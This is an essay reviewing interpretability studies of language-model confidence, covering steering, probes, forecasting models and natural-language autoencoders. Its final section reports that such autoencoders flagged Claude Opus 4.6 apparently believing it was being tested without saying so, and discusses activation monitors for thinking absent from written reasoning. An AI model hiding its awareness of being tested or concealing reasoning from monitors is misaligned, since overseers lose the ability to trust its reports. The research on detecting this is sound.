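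Steering might reduce abstention by making the model more confident, or by making it more likely to answer at the same level of confidence. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each route. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule linking confidence to abstention.

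This division is less clear than it seems. The confidence measure is the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the "abstain" option. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained whenever that difference was negative. The measure is therefore very close to the choice it is supposed to explain. The steering direction came from the same difference, so it may capture an inclination to abstain as well as doubt about the answer. A cleaner test would build the direction from confidence in the first round, when Gemma could not abstain. The researchers used the second round so that the direction would come from the context where they applied it, which is also reasonable.

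The experiment shows that an internal direction found on one set of questions can control how often a model answers others, but not that the direction reliably indicates whether its answers are correct. Under the strongest steering towards low confidence, Gemma answered only a third of the questions and got 59% of those right. Under the strongest steering towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 54% right. If its confidence had reliably indicated correctness, its accuracy should have been much higher when it answered only a third.

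The verbal ratings helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for token probabilities. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so a model may have no single quantity that should be called its confidence.

### How a stated confidence arises

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might form an estimate while processing the answer and use it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating, ending in a colon. A token's activation can't draw on later tokens, so at the line break the network has processed the answer but not the request.

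Steering at the line break changed the confidence the model then stated, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed it, but the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

The researchers also copied the line-break activation from a question on which the model had low confidence into one on which it had high confidence. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised the stated confidence. These effects were larger than the disruption caused by swapping activations between two questions with similar confidence.

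In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues cut some of the links that carry information from earlier tokens to the final colon. Cutting the colon's links to the question and answer changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more than cutting a link to an irrelevant token. With a short prompt, cutting its link to the line break changed the rating up to 21% of the time. This is consistent with the model forming an estimate early and retrieving it when it has to state a number. The effects were partial, and the researchers accept that other routes may contribute.

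Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while a probe on the line-break activation explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the rest as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But they fitted the probe to stated confidence, not to whether the answer was correct, so part of the rest could be something cruder, such as a tendency to give higher numbers on some topics.

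Probes could also read confidence from the token after the line break, where steering had no effect. Anyone using only probes would have concluded that this token mattered too.

A bias can enter between an internal estimate and the stated number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with 3 billion parameters. They took wrong answers that the models had given with high confidence and kept the cases where swapping in the right answer lowered the confidence. By comparing the two versions, they traced the high confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Steering the ten most important components in one of the models, Qwen, reduced its calibration error on one set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11.

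For Llama, the strongest correction reduced the calibration error from 0.57 to 0.02 and gave a Brier score of 0.161. A milder correction left a calibration error of 0.06 but gave a better Brier score, 0.146, so the strongest one probably removed some useful differences between questions along with the bias. Zhao and colleagues stress that they traced the model's stated confidence, not its uncertainty. If adjusting a few components can change the stated confidence this much, it is a poor guide to the level of any underlying credence.

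All these experiments concern a model's confidence in its own answer, and a model may handle the probability of an event differently. A researcher could run the same tests on event probabilities by putting a description of the café before the line break and a request for its chance of survival after it.

### Probes on a forecasting model

Forecasts come closer to event probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions about future news. For each question, the model reads some articles, reasons, and gives a short answer with a probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether the answer would be correct.

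| | Probe | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Calibration error | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Calibration error, Sky Sports questions | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Calibration error, Al Jazeera questions | 0.140 | 0.178 |

The probe and the stated probability separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, but the stated probability was too high at the top of the scale. When the model stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. The last two rows show results for questions from different sources than the training questions. On Al Jazeera questions, calibration error rose sharply for both methods. On Sky Sports questions, it rose for the probe but hardly changed for the stated probability.

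The study's title suggests that the model knows more than it states, but this comparison only weakly supports that. The probe was trained on thousands of questions with known outcomes, while the stated probability was not corrected against known outcomes. Since the two discriminate equally well, isotonic regression on the stated probability might have closed most of the gap. In the study's tests on mathematics problems, the stated confidence of a model trained for calibration had an error of 0.125 after isotonic regression, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143.

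Better discrimination by the probe would be stronger evidence of unreported information. Sarfati and colleagues found this in a different model, GLM-4.5-Air, where the probe's AUROC was 0.783, against 0.691 for the stated probability. The advantage remained after they removed replies in which the written reasoning had already revealed a probability. For the related GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage was uncertain after a similar check.

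The researchers also removed one news article at a time and asked for a new forecast. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 5 points, and in 107 of these the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. In 78.5% of those 107 cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast. So the activations can reflect the influence of evidence that the written reasoning leaves out. But the researchers didn't steer the model along the probe's direction, so these results don't show that the quantity the probe measures produces the forecast.

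Much of the forecast seems to be in place before the model reasons. When the researchers made a 32-billion-parameter version answer immediately, without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of the questions. Its average confidence on each question had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its average confidence after reasoning. This correlation is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that different pieces of reasoning lead to different probabilities, because averaging several replies removes much of that variation.

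### Three measures of confidence that disagree

If stated confidence, probes and repeated sampling all measured the same credence, they should agree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared the three measures on factual and mathematical questions in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

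The models' stated confidence was inconsistent across different ways of asking for it. The researchers asked for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing when wrong answers lost points. The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, and −0.07 between numbers and choices. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 87% of cases, but passed on about a quarter of those questions. These are small models, and larger ones may be more consistent, but a comparison with people that asks for confidence in only one way could give a very different result if it asked in another.

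Ghosh and colleagues compared the three measures after calibration, using 842 questions for which all three were available. The discrimination column shows the discrimination term from Murphy's decomposition, and higher is better.

| Measure | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

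The stated label had the lowest calibration error because its values stayed close to the overall share of correct answers, but it was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Sampling separated them best and had the best Brier score, although its calibration error was twice that of the stated label.

Before calibration, the raw stated confidence and the probe's output had a correlation of only 0.09. Calibration raised it to 0.83, mostly by giving both measures higher values for easy sets of questions and lower values for hard ones. Two measures can therefore correlate highly across mixed sets even when they disagree on individual questions.

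### What a probe might be detecting instead

A probe trained on labels can learn to use information that the model never uses. If an activation has 4,000 numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit 500 labelled sentences perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing on new sentences exposes this overfitting, but the probe may still pass by detecting something that is only correlated with the model's confidence. Suppose a model gets 90% of geography questions right and 30% of sports questions, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only the topic would reach an AUROC of 0.81 without measuring confidence in any particular answer.

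Ghosh and colleagues checked for this by training a classifier on the words of the question alone. Their probes, which predicted whether the model's sampled answers would disagree, usually beat chance within the first few layers on factual questions. In 9 of 11 comparisons, the word classifier did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe first succeeded. The best probe from deeper in the network beat the word classifier in all 11, which suggests that later layers add information. But picking the best of many layers exaggerates the probe's advantage.

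Lepori and colleagues' directions are less open to this objection. They are averages of differences between matched sentences, so they are less likely to fit accidents in the data, and they transferred to sentences that were impossible for other reasons. But the transfer does not show what the directions represent. People chose the category of every sentence, and nearly everyone agrees that nobody can clean a cloud, so a direction for "most people would call this impossible" would separate the sentences as well as one for "this is impossible".

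Negation is another well-known difficulty. In 2024 Levinstein and Herrmann reported that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. A probe might classify "Paris is in France" as true merely because "Paris" and "France" go together, and it would then also classify "Paris is not in France" as true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found this pattern in early layers. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect on similar facts, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated facts was close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, probes with the same training worked well on negated facts too.

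*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had already questioned Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion, suggesting that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a weak standard because 0.5 is chance level. The early failures no longer show that truth probes cannot handle negation, but they are still a reason to test probes at every layer on negated statements. For an event, the equivalent test is whether a probe's estimates for "the café will stay open" and "the café will not stay open" add up to about 100%.

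### Training where people are right and testing where they err

To find out whether a direction follows the truth or popular opinion, a researcher can train a probe on cases that people get right and test it on cases that they get wrong.

1. Choose yes-or-no cases with answers that can be checked, and have at least 20 people judge each one.
2. Train the probe only on cases that a clear majority got right, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Use some of these cases to choose the layer.
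3. Test it on cases that a clear majority got wrong, again with equal numbers of each answer, and on new cases that people got right.
4. Run the same test on a classifier that uses only the words, and on a probe trained with shuffled labels.

In the mistaken cases, the popular answer is always the opposite of the true one. An AUROC of 0.80 against the truth is therefore 0.20 against popular opinion. With 50 true and 50 false cases, guessing would usually give an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61, so a result in that range favours neither truth nor popular opinion.

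The invented town's cafés suit this design. The training cases could include chain cafés on busy streets, where the street totals give nearly the right answer, and the test cases could include independent cafés on the same streets, where they give a wrong one.

A probe that follows popular opinion in this test does not show that the truth is missing from the network. Suppose an activation contains both, along separate directions $u$ and $v$ at right angles to each other:

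$$h = a\,t\,u + b\,m\,v$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, $m$ is 1 if most people believe it and −1 if they don't, and $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly the network represents each. In the training cases $t$ and $m$ are always equal, so the difference between the averages for true and false statements points along $au+bv$. The position of a new statement along that direction is proportional to

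$$a^2t + b^2m$$

If $a=1$ and $b=2$, a true statement that most people disbelieve scores $1-4=-3$, and the probe classifies it as false because its classification depends on whichever signal is stronger. A probe that used only $u$ would classify every statement correctly.

A second stage can separate the two signals. The researcher trains two new probes on a mix of cases that people get right and cases they get wrong, labelling the cases with the true answers for one probe and the majority's answers for the other. The researcher then tests both probes on cases where people make a kind of mistake that was not in the training data. If both succeed, the network represents what is true as well as what people believe, and steering can help show which one guides the model's answers.

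Steering along the truth direction should change the model's stated probability and its bets, while leaving its prediction of a survey result mostly unchanged. If the stated probability instead changes with steering along the direction for popular opinion, the model is probably predicting what raters would say. Like tests that use only the model's answers, this test can't easily separate the truth from what experts believe.

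### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools avoid labels by turning activations into written descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

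During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, such descriptions pointed to cases in which the model seemed to believe someone was testing it but did not mention this. Other methods supported the finding. However, the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a plausible detail may not correspond to anything in the activation.

A researcher could apply the tool to a model reading about a café and see whether the description mentions that the café will probably close. This wouldn't require training a probe on human ratings. But the part of the tool that writes the description began as a copy of the model under study, so it might add its own guess about the café. The researcher would also have to convert "probably" into a number, and models and people don't always give such words the same meaning.

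*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor models by inspecting their activations directly, because more of a model's thinking now takes place without appearing in its written reasoning. A monitor can be useful even if it only flags suspicious cases for someone to check, but a tool that measures a credence would have to tell 60% from 70%.
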